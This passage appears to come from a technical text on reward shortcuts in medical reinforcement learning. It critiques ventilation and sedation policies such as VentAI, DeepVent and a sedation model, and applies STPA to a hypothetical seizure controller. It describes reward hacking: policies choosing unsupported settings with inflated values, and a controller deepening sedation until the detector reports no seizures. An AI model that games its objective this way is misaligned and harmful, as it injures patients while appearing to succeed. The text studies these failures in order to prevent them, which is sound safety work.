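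*ABC'S of AI* suggests repeating the analysis with discount factors of 0.5 to 0.7, since the study tried only values from 0.90 to 0.99, which all give great weight to distant outcomes. This could help separate immediate effects from long-term ones, but such low factors would be a poor choice for the objective itself. With a factor of 0.5, a death five steps away subtracts only about 0.6 points, less than the +1 reward for a single immediate decrease in norepinephrine. A more direct test would remove that reward, retrain the rule on mortality alone and compare when the two versions start vasopressin. If they agreed, the norepinephrine reward would be unlikely to explain the advice, and the remaining question about confounding would be left to a randomised trial.

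## Shortcuts found in ventilation and sedation policies

A mechanical ventilator keeps a patient breathing but can injure the lungs if its settings are wrong. Studies of learned control mostly concern three settings: tidal volume, which is the size of each breath in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight; PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure), which stops the lungs from collapsing between breaths; and FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the gas. Ventilated patients usually need sedatives too, and heavy sedation tends to keep them on the machine longer, so some researchers train one policy for ventilation and sedation together. Several published policies chose settings that clinicians rarely use. Many of the other shortcuts are ones that researchers warned about or that follow from a reward formula, but the papers do not report a policy taking them.

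### Weaning and the missing price of sedation

Weaning is the process of taking a patient off the ventilator. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, notes that clinicians have no consistent view of the best protocol, and that stopping too early raises the risk of complications and death. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, trained policies that chose every ten minutes among eight actions, the ventilator on or off combined with one of four sedation levels. The reward was the sum of a term for vital signs, a term for time off the ventilator and a term for time on it:

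$$r^{\text{vitals}}=C_1\sum_v\left[\sigma(v_t-v_{\min})-\sigma(v_t-v_{\max})+\tfrac12\right]-C_2\max\left(0,\tfrac{|v_{t+1}-v_t|}{v_t}-0.2\right)$$

$$r^{\text{off}}=C_3[\text{on}\to\text{off}]+C_4[\text{off}\to\text{off}]-C_5k,\qquad r^{\text{on}}=C_6[\text{on}\to\text{on}]-C_7[\text{off}\to\text{on}]$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, a bracket equals 1 when the transition inside it occurs, and $k$ counts the unmet criteria for removing the breathing tube. The policy gains points for vital signs within range and loses points when one changes by more than 20% between measurements. The paper describes time on the ventilator as a penalty, so $C_6$ must be negative.

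The reward does not include the sedative dose. It partly accounts for the dose through time on the ventilator, because an oversedated patient is hard to wean. While the patient remains ventilated, though, a lighter dose does not in itself increase the reward, and deep sedation may make pulse and breathing fluctuate less, which would reduce the penalty under $C_2$. Prasad and colleagues did not report that their policies oversedated anyone, but they found that the advice was considerably sensitive to the relative weights of the reward's components. Their neural-network version matched the doctors' sedation level only 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four levels. A version based on decision trees matched it 58% of the time.

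The formula contains another possible shortcut because it awards $C_3$ as soon as the ventilator comes off, whether or not the patient stays off. Taking a patient off and putting them back on earns $C_3-C_7$ over two steps, while leaving them off for two steps earns $2C_4$. If the first sum is larger, the highest-scoring policy repeatedly removes and replaces the breathing tube. The paper gives no values for the constants and reports no such cycling, but anyone who has the constants can check, without patient data, whether the formula favors it.

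Reintubations were less frequent in admissions where doctors' decisions matched those of the tree-based policy. This is weak evidence of benefit, because difficult patients may both need more reintubations and prompt more unusual decisions. The policy also had no fatal outcomes to learn from, because the researchers excluded patients who died in hospital, reasoning that weaning has little influence on such deaths.

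### VentAI and very small breaths

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, built VentAI, a policy that set tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2 every four hours for up to 72 hours. Each setting had seven levels, giving 343 combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. Survival was measured at 90 days in the Boston records used for training and at hospital discharge in an outside dataset. The method closely followed the AI Clinician's, with 650 patient states, 500 candidate models and importance sampling.

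VentAI's estimated return was 83.3 in the Boston data and 84.1 in the outside data, compared with 51.1 for clinicians. For two example patients, both of whom died, the paper reports rewards of +96 and +98 for VentAI's choices. Nobody treated either patient with VentAI, so these figures can only be the model's predictions. The clinicians' estimated return also looks too low. The paper reports that the best policy beat that estimate by 42.6 points but beat the clinicians' observed behaviour by only 22.6, which implies an observed return of about 71. Discounting may explain part of the 20-point difference.

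Many of VentAI's choices agreed with current guidelines. It chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg three times as often as clinicians did, never went above 15 mL/kg, and chose FiO2 above 55% less than half as often. But it also chose tidal volumes of 2.5 to 5 mL/kg about 2,450 times in 36,225 test decisions, and the reported increase of 5,119% implies that clinicians had chosen them about 47 times. Breaths this small remove less carbon dioxide unless the patient breathes faster, and the main version of VentAI did not set the breathing rate. The increase appears in the paper's tables but is not discussed in the main text.

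Estimates that are too high by chance are a plausible cause. The 650 states and 343 actions form 222,950 state-action pairs, but the Boston dataset held only about 181,000 decisions, most of which used common settings. As with the rare treatments in sepsis, a few survivors could make an unusual combination look excellent. The paper includes no test that could distinguish this explanation from a real benefit of smaller breaths.

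VentAI also changed the settings more often than clinicians did throughout the 72 hours. In the two illustrated cases, it made 23 changes to the clinicians' 16, and 25 to their 5. Peine and colleagues present this as a sign of individual treatment, but the reward does not penalize changes, so the extra changes could equally be noise. When two combinations of settings have nearly equal estimated values, a small shift in a laboratory result can move the patient into another state and reverse the choice.

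### DeepVent and impossible values

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) kept the 343 actions and four-hour steps but replaced the table of states with a neural network. It compared two ways of training that network. The double deep Q-network (DDQN) uses one network to pick the best next action and another to value it, to reduce the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. Conservative Q-learning, the second method, produced the policy named DeepVent.

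DDQN often recommended tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, which clinicians rarely use and which earlier studies associate with lung injury and death. It also chose PEEP settings across the range up to 15 cmH2O, while the doctors mostly chose settings between 0 and 5. Plots of how often each policy chose each setting revealed these differences. DeepVent mostly stayed within the doctors' usual ranges.

DeepVent's developers suspected that DDQN overvalued situations with little data. The reward in the evaluation data was +1 for survival at 90 days and −1 for death, so no policy could earn an average above 1. DDQN's average estimates exceeded 1, and the excess was larger for patients with at least one extreme measurement. DeepVent's stayed below 1. An average estimate above the maximum must be wrong, and this error can be found without a trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes choosing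 actions that have inflated values and no support in the data as a reward hack, although such a policy would not achieve its predicted return on real patients.

Kondrup and colleagues offer the link between inflated values and dangerous settings only as a hypothesis. Their test sorted patients by how unusual they were, but the hypothesis concerns unusual settings. A more direct test would compare the overestimate for breaths above 15 mL/kg with that for ordinary breaths.

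The training reward suggests a second explanation. Before the final step, the policy received rewards for changes in a modified APACHE II score, a measure of how far a patient's physiology is from normal. The researchers removed FiO2 and breathing rate from the score so that the policy would not favour normal values of either, but they kept arterial pH, which a ventilator can raise in many patients by giving larger breaths that clear more carbon dioxide. The best discount factor in their search was 0.75 per four-hour step. With that discount, a final reward 18 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight at the first decision, so an immediate improvement of 2% of the score's range outweighs the difference between survival and death. A policy trained this way could favour large breaths for their quick effect on pH even if its value estimates were accurate. The physicians' recorded return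 of 0.502 suggests that the evaluation used a much milder discount, in which case the researchers evaluated the policy on a different objective from the one they trained it on.

As printed, the formula even has the wrong sign:

$$r_t=\frac{A_{t+1}-A_t}{\max_A-\min_A}$$

A higher APACHE II score $A$ means a sicker patient, so this expression rewards deterioration. The text describes the reward as encouraging improvement, so the expression is probably a misprint, but the same error in the code would train the policy to make patients worse.

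Even with the sign corrected, the policy would still earn points for brief improvements. If the score improves by 10% of its range and returns to its old value one step later, the policy gains 0.1 and then loses 0.075 after discounting, a net gain of 0.025. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ scores the patient's condition. In the same example, the gain and loss then cancel exactly. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, recall the proof that adding such a term leaves the best policy unchanged. They also warn that giving a point whenever blood pressure is between 70 and 80 would probably encourage treatments that simply raise the pressure.

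### What conservative Q-learning changes

Ordinary Q-learning adjusts its values to reduce the error in the update rule. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to that error. For a recorded state $s$ in which the clinician chose $a_{\text{data}}$, the penalty is

$$\alpha\left[\tau\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\right)-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\right]$$

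The first term in the brackets is a smooth version of the highest value among all the actions, with $\tau$ controlling the smoothness, and the second is the value of the clinician's action. Training therefore lowers the values of actions with high estimated values and raises those of actions in the records, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does so. Kondrup and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and describe the first term as an average over actions instead of a smooth maximum.

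For example, clinicians in some state might choose setting A 98% of the time and setting B 2%, while the current values are 0.6 for A and 1.3 for B. With $\tau=1$, the smooth maximum gives A a share of 33% and B a share of 67%. The penalty compares these shares with how often clinicians chose each setting, so it pushes B's value down and A's up with equal force. On its own, it would stop only when A's value exceeded B's by $\log(0.98/0.02)$, or about 3.9. The update error opposes the penalty, so the final values balance the two.

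The penalty would lower B's estimated value in the same way if B really were the better treatment. DeepVent's avoidance of rare settings therefore shows that the penalty works, but not that overestimation caused DDQN's choices. The penalty also cannot correct an omission in the reward. If doctors routinely use a harmful setting, the penalty raises that setting's estimated value. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that policies trained with such methods may still recommend unsafe actions that occur in the data.

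Staying close to the records on average does not guarantee safe settings for each patient either. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several policies on 98 digital twins, computer models of the heart and lungs calibrated with data from patients in Aachen. The safety limits covered blood oxygen, blood carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts a policy to actions resembling those in the records. T-CQL, the researchers' own method, accounts for the patient's recent history and increases the conservative penalty where the model is uncertain.

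| Policy | Estimated return from old records | Safety limits met in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

The two measures rank the first three policies in opposite order. DDQN did worst in simulation, at 22.5%, so the conservative penalty helped, but not enough to match the clinicians. T-CQL's advantage over clinicians is about four twins in 98. The simulator may also be wrong about real patients, but it exposed a disagreement that the old records had not.

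Yousuf and colleagues found another weakness in comparisons based on how often a policy chooses each setting, which is that they ignore which patients get which settings. If half the patients need small breaths and half need larger ones, a policy that swaps the two groups will still match the clinicians' overall distribution perfectly. The charts that made DeepVent look safe could not show such a swap. In the study by Yousuf and colleagues, the policies' tidal volumes had much the same overall distribution as the clinicians'. The team then trained a model to estimate how typical each setting was for the particular patient. One policy's tidal volumes had a log-likelihood of −11.8 and another's −167.8, where lower means less typical.

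Across the three policies in that study, estimated return rose as the match with the records fell. The policy that matched the records best had a return of −6.9, and the one that matched them worst had −3.0, compared with −8.8 for clinicians. A policy using conservative Q-learning fell between these two but matched the records far less well than the first. Overestimation would produce this pattern, but so would real improvements on clinical practice. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) addresses the same problem by estimating the uncertainty of each value and avoiding potentially harmful actions in unfamiliar states.

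### Rewards for longer ventilation and for the controller's own settings

Survival is a blunt measure of how well someone set a ventilator, so recent studies reward more specific goals. Yousuf and colleagues' policy chose six settings every hour, including the ventilation mode and breathing rate, and its reward was

$$r=r_{\text{range}}-1+w\,\frac{\text{VFD}}{\Delta t_{\max}}$$

The first term, between 0 and 1, is the weighted share of seven measurements that are within their safe ranges. VFD is the number of ventilator-free days. For a survivor who needs no second intubation, it equals $\Delta t_{\max}$ (usually 28 or 30) minus the days on the ventilator. The researchers subtract 1 at every step because a policy could otherwise prolong a stable patient's ventilation to collect points. They warn of this possible shortcut but do not report observing it.

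Their correction leaves part of the incentive in place. If all seven measurements stay in range, the first two terms cancel, leaving only the bonus for ventilator-free days, which the policy receives every hour until ventilation ends. With a 28-day limit and their discount factor of 0.99, the policy earns about $35w$ for a stable survivor who comes off after two days and about $61w$ for one who comes off after seven. Yousuf and colleagues argue that the bonus avoids the problem because it falls to zero as the stay approaches the limit, but the total increases with time on the ventilator for about the first week. Penalties for measurements out of range can outweigh this increase, and the negative average returns suggest that they usually did. The learned values were also lower for longer episodes, with a correlation of −0.33, but a reward based on mortality alone gave −0.31, so the new reward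 explains little of this correlation.

Yu and colleagues' policy chose five settings every two hours, from 13,440 possible combinations. Its final reward was +1 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −1 if not. At other steps, the reward was half the normalised fall in the APACHE II score plus half the normalised fall in driving pressure, the difference between peak airway pressure and PEEP. Lower driving pressure is associated with less lung injury, but in pressure-controlled ventilation it depends almost entirely on settings that the policy chooses. The policy can therefore increase its reward by turning the pressure down, even when the patient then clears too little carbon dioxide. The researchers guarded against this in the evaluation by counting lower pressure only when oxygen and carbon dioxide were within limits, but the training reward had no such condition.

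*Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics* (2024) uses separate reward terms for the patient's measurements and the ventilator's settings, so the reward explicitly penalizes aggressive ventilation. The weights still determine which goals the policy will give up to meet others. In the paper's example for a 30-year-old woman, the penalty weight is 4 for a heart rate outside 74 to 81 beats per minute and 0.25 for oxygen saturation outside 88% to 95%.

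### What sedation rewards leave out

Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to choose hourly doses of propofol, a sedative, and fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. They used records of 1,757 patients, all of whom survived. The reward used mean arterial pressure (MAP) and the Riker Sedation–Agitation Scale (SAS), on which 1 means unarousable, 4 calm and cooperative, and 7 dangerously agitated:

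$$r_{\text{MAP}}=2\sigma(\text{MAP}-65)-2\sigma(\text{MAP}-85)-1$$

$$r_{\text{SAS}}=2\sigma(\text{SAS}-3)-2\sigma(\text{SAS}-4)-1$$

If the combined distance from the two target ranges had fallen since the previous hour, the policy received $r_{\text{SAS}}+r_{\text{MAP}}-0.02\times\text{dose}$. Otherwise it received zero.

According to the paper, each term is close to 1 within its target range. That is true of blood pressure, whose range is 20 mmHg wide, but the sedation range is one point wide, so its two curves overlap and the term never rises above −0.51. The totals below leave out the dose penalty and assume that the distance from target has fallen.

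| Patient | SAS | MAP (mmHg) | Sedation term | Pressure term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, normal pressure | 4 | 75 | −0.54 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Unarousable, normal pressure | 1 | 75 | −0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Calm, high pressure | 4 | 95 | −0.54 | −1.00 | −1.54 |

The formula deducts 0.32 points for making a calm patient unarousable and about 2 for letting blood pressure leave its range. Propofol lowers blood pressure, so the formula can favour using it for that purpose. Suppose a calm patient has a pressure of 95, and a large dose brings it down to 80 but leaves the patient unarousable. The formula adds millimetres of mercury to points on the sedation scale, so the distance from target falls from 10 to 2, and the policy receives 0.13 minus the dose penalty. It receives zero for leaving the patient calm at 95, so deep sedation scores higher if the dose is below about 6.5 units.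 The paper defines the dose only as the amount of medication given, so the formula alone does not show whether the penalty would prevent this.

As printed, the zero rule also makes a partial improvement score worse than no improvement. If a calm patient's pressure rises from 55 to 60, the policy receives about −1.5, because the pressure is still too low. If it stays at 55, the policy receives zero.

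The discount factor was 0.001, so an effect one hour later counted a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Adding penalties for delirium or days on the ventilator would therefore have had almost no effect on the policy. The policy's 14 patient measurements did not include the sedation score, so it chose doses without information on how sedated the patient was.

Eghbali and colleagues report that, on unseen records, the policy managed sedation 8% better than clinicians and blood pressure 26% better. Blood pressure also carried the larger reward, but this does not prove that the weighting caused the larger gain. None of the sedation studies discussed here documents a policy that oversedated patients to satisfy its objective. Eghbali and colleagues excluded patients with status epilepticus and severe brain injury, for whom sedation follows different rules, so the results provide little evidence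 about the hypothetical seizure controller.

Deep sedation moves a sedation score below its target range, so the score gives some protection against oversedation that a count of seizures lacks. But the score measures only behaviour. Propofol does not relieve pain, and a patient can be in pain but too sedated to grimace or move. The reward contains no measure of pain, so a policy could reach the target with propofol while giving too little fentanyl. A quiet patient with delirium may also appear suitably calm. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* made delirium the outcome to avoid, so designers can include at least that harm in the objective. *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Ren and Dong, 2020) added a supervised short-term goal to keep patients stable during treatment,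 but stability does not measure pain or delirium.

Penalizing low blood pressure can limit propofol doses, because too much of the drug lowers blood pressure. This safeguard fails if a nurse or another controller responds with a vasopressor, which returns the pressure to normal and removes the penalty, so the deep sedation can continue. Eghbali and colleagues' reward and list of measurements do not include vasopressors, so their policy could not tell a patient with naturally normal pressure from one who needed a drug to maintain it.

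Researchers controlled propofol in simulation much earlier. Prasad and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Moore and colleagues that aimed to hold simulated patients at a chosen level of sedation, and a 2014 study by Padmanabhan and colleagues that controlled both sedation and arterial pressure. Such a simulator predicts drug concentrations and their immediate effects. If it does not model delirium, pain or infection, researchers cannot use it to detect a policy that would cause them, however many simulated patients they test.

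Anaesthetists can also use a depth-of-anaesthesia index, which a monitor calculates from the EEG. A reward for keeping the index near a target, such as $-|I_t-50|$ on a scale from 0 to 100, penalises a flat EEG, which gives an index near zero. The reward does not limit how long the patient stays anaesthetised, and the index is a poor measure of pain. Muscle activity can also affect the index, so a drug that paralyses the muscles may lower it without deepening unconsciousness. A controller that could give such a drug might then reach its target while the patient was too lightly anaesthetised.

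### Stimulating the brain to suppress seizures

Some devices treat epilepsy with electrical pulses instead of drugs. Guez, Vincent, Avoli and Pineau applied reinforcement learning to this kind of treatment in their 2008 paper, *Adaptive Treatment of Epilepsy via Batch-mode Reinforcement Learning*. Peine and colleagues cite it among earlier medical uses of the method but do not describe its reward, so their account does not show how the reward weighed stimulation.

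An invented example shows why the size of the penalty for stimulation matters. Without treatment, a patient has 20 seizure-minutes an hour. Constant stimulation reduces this to 5, and stimulating for only 10 minutes an hour, when a seizure seems likely, reduces it to 6. If the controller loses one point for each seizure-minute and $c$ points for each minute of stimulation, constant stimulation scores $-5-60c$ an hour and selective stimulation scores $-6-10c$. Constant stimulation scores best only if $c$ is below 0.02, and selective stimulation scores best if $c$ is between 0.02 and 1.4.

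That wide margin depends on an accurate detector. Stimulation pulses leave electrical artefacts in the EEG that can hide a seizure. If they hid all five seizure-minutes that remain under constant stimulation, the score for constant stimulation would become $-60c$. The controller would then stimulate constantly for any penalty $c$ below 0.12, including 0.05, which would work with a reliable detector.

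## STPA step by step on a seizure controller

A policy that takes a shortcut through its objective is doing what its training shaped it to do. It can harm the patient even when the sensor, pump and software all meet their specifications. An analysis that starts from broken parts has trouble with such accidents. STPA looks for unsafe commands, so it doesn't depend on finding a part that fails.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

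STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents that Leveson sets out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the weakened tank bursts under pressure. Engineers estimate how likely each event is and add barriers between them. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. People, software and hardware have to keep a system's behaviour within constraints, and an accident happens when they do not. A broken part can cause this, but so can a flawed requirement or a missing measurement.

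Thomas (2018) illustrates this with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. The aircraft's software used two signs to detect whether the plane had landed, a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The plane touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The wheel brakes did not work for four seconds. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the plane, did not deploy for nine seconds, by which time the plane was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had operated as designed. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

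The designers sensibly required that the plane be on the ground before these systems engaged, but the measurable signs they used to detect this were wrong in those conditions. A count of seizure-minutes can likewise be a wrong sign that a patient is doing well.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains why testing parts separately can miss such accidents. Separate testing assumes that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the full system, and that feedback loops do not affect the parts. The hypothetical seizure controller, which adjusts an antiseizure drug and a sedative according to an EEG detector, breaks both assumptions. The detector could pass a test on recordings from lightly sedated patients, the pumps could deliver the right doses, and the policy could reliably reduce the number of detected seizures. The danger appears only when they work together, because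 the sedative changes the EEG that the detector reads.

STAMP can describe almost any accident as inadequate control after it has happened, so the theory is hard to refute. Its fit with the sedation shortcut is therefore weak evidence that STPA would find the shortcut in advance. Whether STPA would do so depends on whether its four steps lead a team to write the shortcut down.

### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

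Leveson and Thomas define a loss as something unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. For the seizure controller, the team might agree on two:

- L-1: The patient dies or suffers lasting injury.
- L-2: The patient spends avoidable time unconscious or in intensive care.

The two losses leave out seizures, sedatives and software because naming a cause this early would narrow the search. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard, and the simplest way to write one is to negate the hazard. The last column below, which I added to the standard method, compares each hazard with the controller's reward, which is minus the number of seizure-minutes reported each hour.

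| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint | Does the reward count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: The patient's seizures exceed the agreed limit | L-1, L-2 | Treatment must bring seizures within the limit in the agreed time | Yes, as far as the detector can see them |
| H-2: The patient is under deep sedation without a current indication | L-1, L-2 | Deep sedation must have a current indication | No |
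| H-3: The patient's blood pressure or breathing is outside safe limits | L-1 | Both must stay within safe limits | No |
| H-4: Staff cannot tell whether the patient is having seizures | L-1, L-2 | Staff must be able to establish this throughout treatment | No |

H-2 includes the phrase "without a current indication" because deep sedation alone should not count as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas exclude states that a system must enter to do its job. Their example is an aircraft in flight, which could crash but has to fly. Similarly, patients with refractory status epilepticus may need deep sedation. "The patient is unsafely sedated" would also fail, since it does not define what is unsafe. The phrase in H-2 is usable only if neurologists list the indications, say how long each one lasts and decide who confirms it.

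H-1 also requires the neurologists to decide how much seizure activity is acceptable, which the reward does not specify. Until they do, the team cannot tell whether inducing a coma is a shortcut or a treatment. If the neurologists accept the four seizure-minutes an hour that remain on the antiseizure drug, replacing the drug with a coma is a shortcut. If they judge that even four minutes threaten lasting injury and that other drugs will not help, the coma may be good treatment.

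The team can also write constraints for what must happen once a hazard has occurred. For H-2, one could be: "If the patient is under deep sedation without a current indication, the system must detect this and lighten the sedation within the agreed time." Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage. Requiring an alarm on the sedative pump, for example, would distract the team from other ways of detecting the problem.

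### Step two: the control structure

A control structure is a diagram of the commands and feedback that can pass between the parts of a system, including people, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. It shows functions rather than wiring. An arrow from a doctor to a controller does not imply that the controller will always receive the command or carry it out.

The patient is at the bottom of the bedside loop. The controller is above the patient and can increase, decrease or hold each of the two infusions. It acts through the pumps and gets feedback from the EEG electrodes through the detector. The clinicians are above the controller. They can start it, set dose limits, override it or switch it off, and they see its doses and the seizure count. They can also deal with the patient directly by examining them, ordering a full EEG reading by a specialist and giving other drugs,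 including vasopressors. They receive blood pressure readings that never reach the controller. Hospital managers are above the clinicians and decide the protocols and staffing.

Development is a second control loop, in which the developers are the controller and the policy is the controlled process. Their commands are to set the reward, choose the training records, start the training and release a version for use. Their feedback is the estimated returns on old records and, after release, any problems the hospital reports. The policy connects the two loops because, once released, it becomes the controller in the bedside loop. Leveson and Thomas's example of a regulated industry has separate control structures for development and operation, so including both requires no change to STPA.

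STPA divides each controller into a control algorithm, which selects commands, and a process model, which is its internal picture of what it controls. In the aircraft's braking software, an engineer can point to the variable that records whether the plane has landed. The seizure policy has a recent seizure count and a set of learned values, but it may contain no variable for "this patient has recovered". Versions of STPA made for machine learning try to address this difference. An analyst can still work out what information the controller would need. Leveson and Thomas do this by listing the controller's responsibilities, then the information each one requires, then the feedback that could supply it.

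| Responsibility | What the controller would need to know | Feedback in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Bring seizures within the limit | How much the patient is seizing | Detector's count |
| Sedate deeply only with an indication | Type of seizure, level of consciousness, which drugs have failed | None |
| Lighten sedation when the indication ends | Depth of sedation, and whether the EEG is quiet because the seizures have stopped | None |
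| Keep blood pressure and breathing within limits | Blood pressure, oxygen level, vasopressor dose | None |

Three of the four rows have no feedback. The controller has the authority to put a patient into a coma but no information about whether the patient needs one. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can expose a mismatch like this before the formal search for unsafe commands begins. A team could immediately add measurements or remove the authority to sedate deeply.

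A flight simulator example in the handbook shows how a capable controller can behave oddly when it lacks feedback. The simulator's rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. When a real plane comes to a stop, its nose dips slightly, and pilots use that movement to judge their braking. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Stronger pedals would not have corrected the braking, because the pilots would still have lacked the feedback that adding the dip would provide.

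### Step three: when increasing the sedative is unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard. In the four types, the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. The table below applies these types to the command "increase sedative". Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazards that could follow. "Deep" means sedated enough to suppress the EEG.

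| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not increase the sedative when convulsive status epilepticus has continued despite a benzodiazepine and a suitable second drug | H-1 |
| Given | The controller increases the sedative to a deep level when the antiseizure drug is keeping seizures within the agreed limit | H-2, H-3, H-4 |
| Given | The controller increases the sedative by a large step when blood pressure is already near its lower limit | H-3 |
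| Too early | The controller increases the sedative to a deep level before the antiseizure drug has had time to act | H-2, H-4 |
| Too late | The controller increases the sedative after the agreed time limit for treating refractory status has passed | H-1 |
| Out of order | The controller increases the sedative to a deep level before staff have secured the patient's airway | H-3 |
| Applied too long | The controller keeps the sedative at a deep level after the indication has ended | H-2, H-3, H-4 |
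| Stopped too soon | The controller withdraws the increase before the agreed period of seizure control is complete | H-1 |

The sedation shortcut combines two unsafe control actions. The controller sedates the patient deeply although the antiseizure drug is keeping seizures within the limit, and it applies the sedative for too long, so the patient never wakes up. Maximizing return favors both actions, since the policy's return is highest when the patient stays deeply sedated throughout.

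The team needed more than the word "given" to write this line. They had to know that the drug can be working adequately while the count is still above zero, which is a clinical judgement. They also had to know that the sedative can lower the count further and that a long coma causes its own harms. Engineers working without a neurologist might have written "when the patient is not having seizures". That line is correct and would catch the sedation of a patient with a seizure count of zero. But it would miss the patient with four seizure-minutes an hour, because that patient is having seizures and more sedative looks like a reasonable response.

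The team did not need to know how the policy works internally, or even what its reward is. STPA is a worst-case method, so a command belongs in the table if the controller can give it and it would be dangerous in that context. This is useful for a learned policy, whose logic nobody can read. However, the table lists the shortcut as one line among eight and doesn't show that it is the most likely. The reward does show this, because it strongly favours deep sedation for a patient who responds to the drug but gives the controller no reason to delay treatment in refractory status.

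Leveson and Thomas require the context to describe the actual state of affairs. A common mistake is to describe it as it appears to the controller. If the team wrote "keeps the sedative at a deep level when the detector reports no seizures", the entry would include some patients who need the coma, and it would make the detector's reading part of the definition of danger. The detector's errors belong in the fourth step, as possible causes.

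The team also has to decide whether "increase sedative" is a continuous command or a single instruction. The table treats it as continuous, so the higher dose lasts until the controller withdraws it. A single instruction to raise the pump rate has no duration, so it cannot be "applied too long". In that case, the danger of leaving the dose high for too long belongs in a table for "decrease sedative", under "not given" or "too late". A team that analysed only the increase and treated it as a single instruction would omit the row about the patient who never wakes up.

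The team also cannot delete a line because a nurse is watching. A safeguard does not make a command safe, since the safeguard may fail in the worst case. The nurse's possible mistakes need separate entries, such as "The clinician does not override the controller when the patient is under deep sedation without a current indication."

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. That claim covers only the ways a command can be wrong. The contexts are open-ended, and the team has to supply them from its own knowledge.

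Negating an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller. For the shortcut, the constraint is that the controller must not sedate the patient deeply while the antiseizure drug is keeping seizures within the limit. To obey this, the controller would have to know how well the drug works alone, which nobody can observe once the sedative is also running. Outside an emergency, the patient therefore has to receive the antiseizure drug first, without deep sedation, for long enough to show its effect, and someone has to record the result.

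### Step four: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe command would not have its intended effect. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because beginners get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. The method sorts scenarios by whether control breaks down in the controller's decision, the feedback, the path that carries the command, or the process under control.

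The central scenario for the seizure controller involves the feedback:

> The antiseizure drug is keeping a patient at four seizure-minutes an hour, which the neurologists accept. The controller increases the sedative until the EEG is nearly flat. The detector finds no seizure rhythm and reports zero. The reward rises from −4 to 0, and nothing in it favors lighter sedation. Infection and low blood pressure develop, but neither affects the count. The clinicians see the zero on the display and take it to mean the treatment is working.

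The example assumes that a sedative can silence the detector in this way. The detector is working correctly, since the trace contains no seizure rhythm. Leveson and Thomas include sensors that give "correct but misleading information" among the causes of inadequate feedback. Their example is an aircraft whose wheels have locked, so that a wheel-speed sensor correctly reports zero while the plane is still moving. Braking can lock the wheels and so produce the reading that suggests the plane has stopped, just as the sedative produces the reading that suggests the patient has recovered. In both cases, the command changes the signal the controller uses to judge its success, so a harmful command appears to have worked.

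A perfect detector would not remove the shortcut, because a coma that really stopped every seizure would still score higher than the drug. With accurate feedback, the fault would lie in the controller's decision, which Leveson and Thomas would class as a flawed control algorithm. The team needs both scenarios because better sensing deals with hidden seizures, but only a change to the objective or to the controller's authority deals with a harm the objective leaves out.

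Writing out the scenario also helps the team test a proposed repair. Suppose the designers make the detector mark a suppressed EEG as unreadable and score each unreadable hour at the last readable count. For the patient with four seizure-minutes on the drug, the coma now scores −4 an hour, the same as the drug, so its advantage disappears. But a patient in refractory convulsive status might have 18 seizure-minutes on the drug. The coma would then also score −18, so the reward would no longer favor a treatment that the patient needs. The controller could also learn to sedate just short of the level at which the detector marks the EEG as unreadable. The repair fails because neither the reward nor the detector contains the indication for the coma, which a clinician has to supply.

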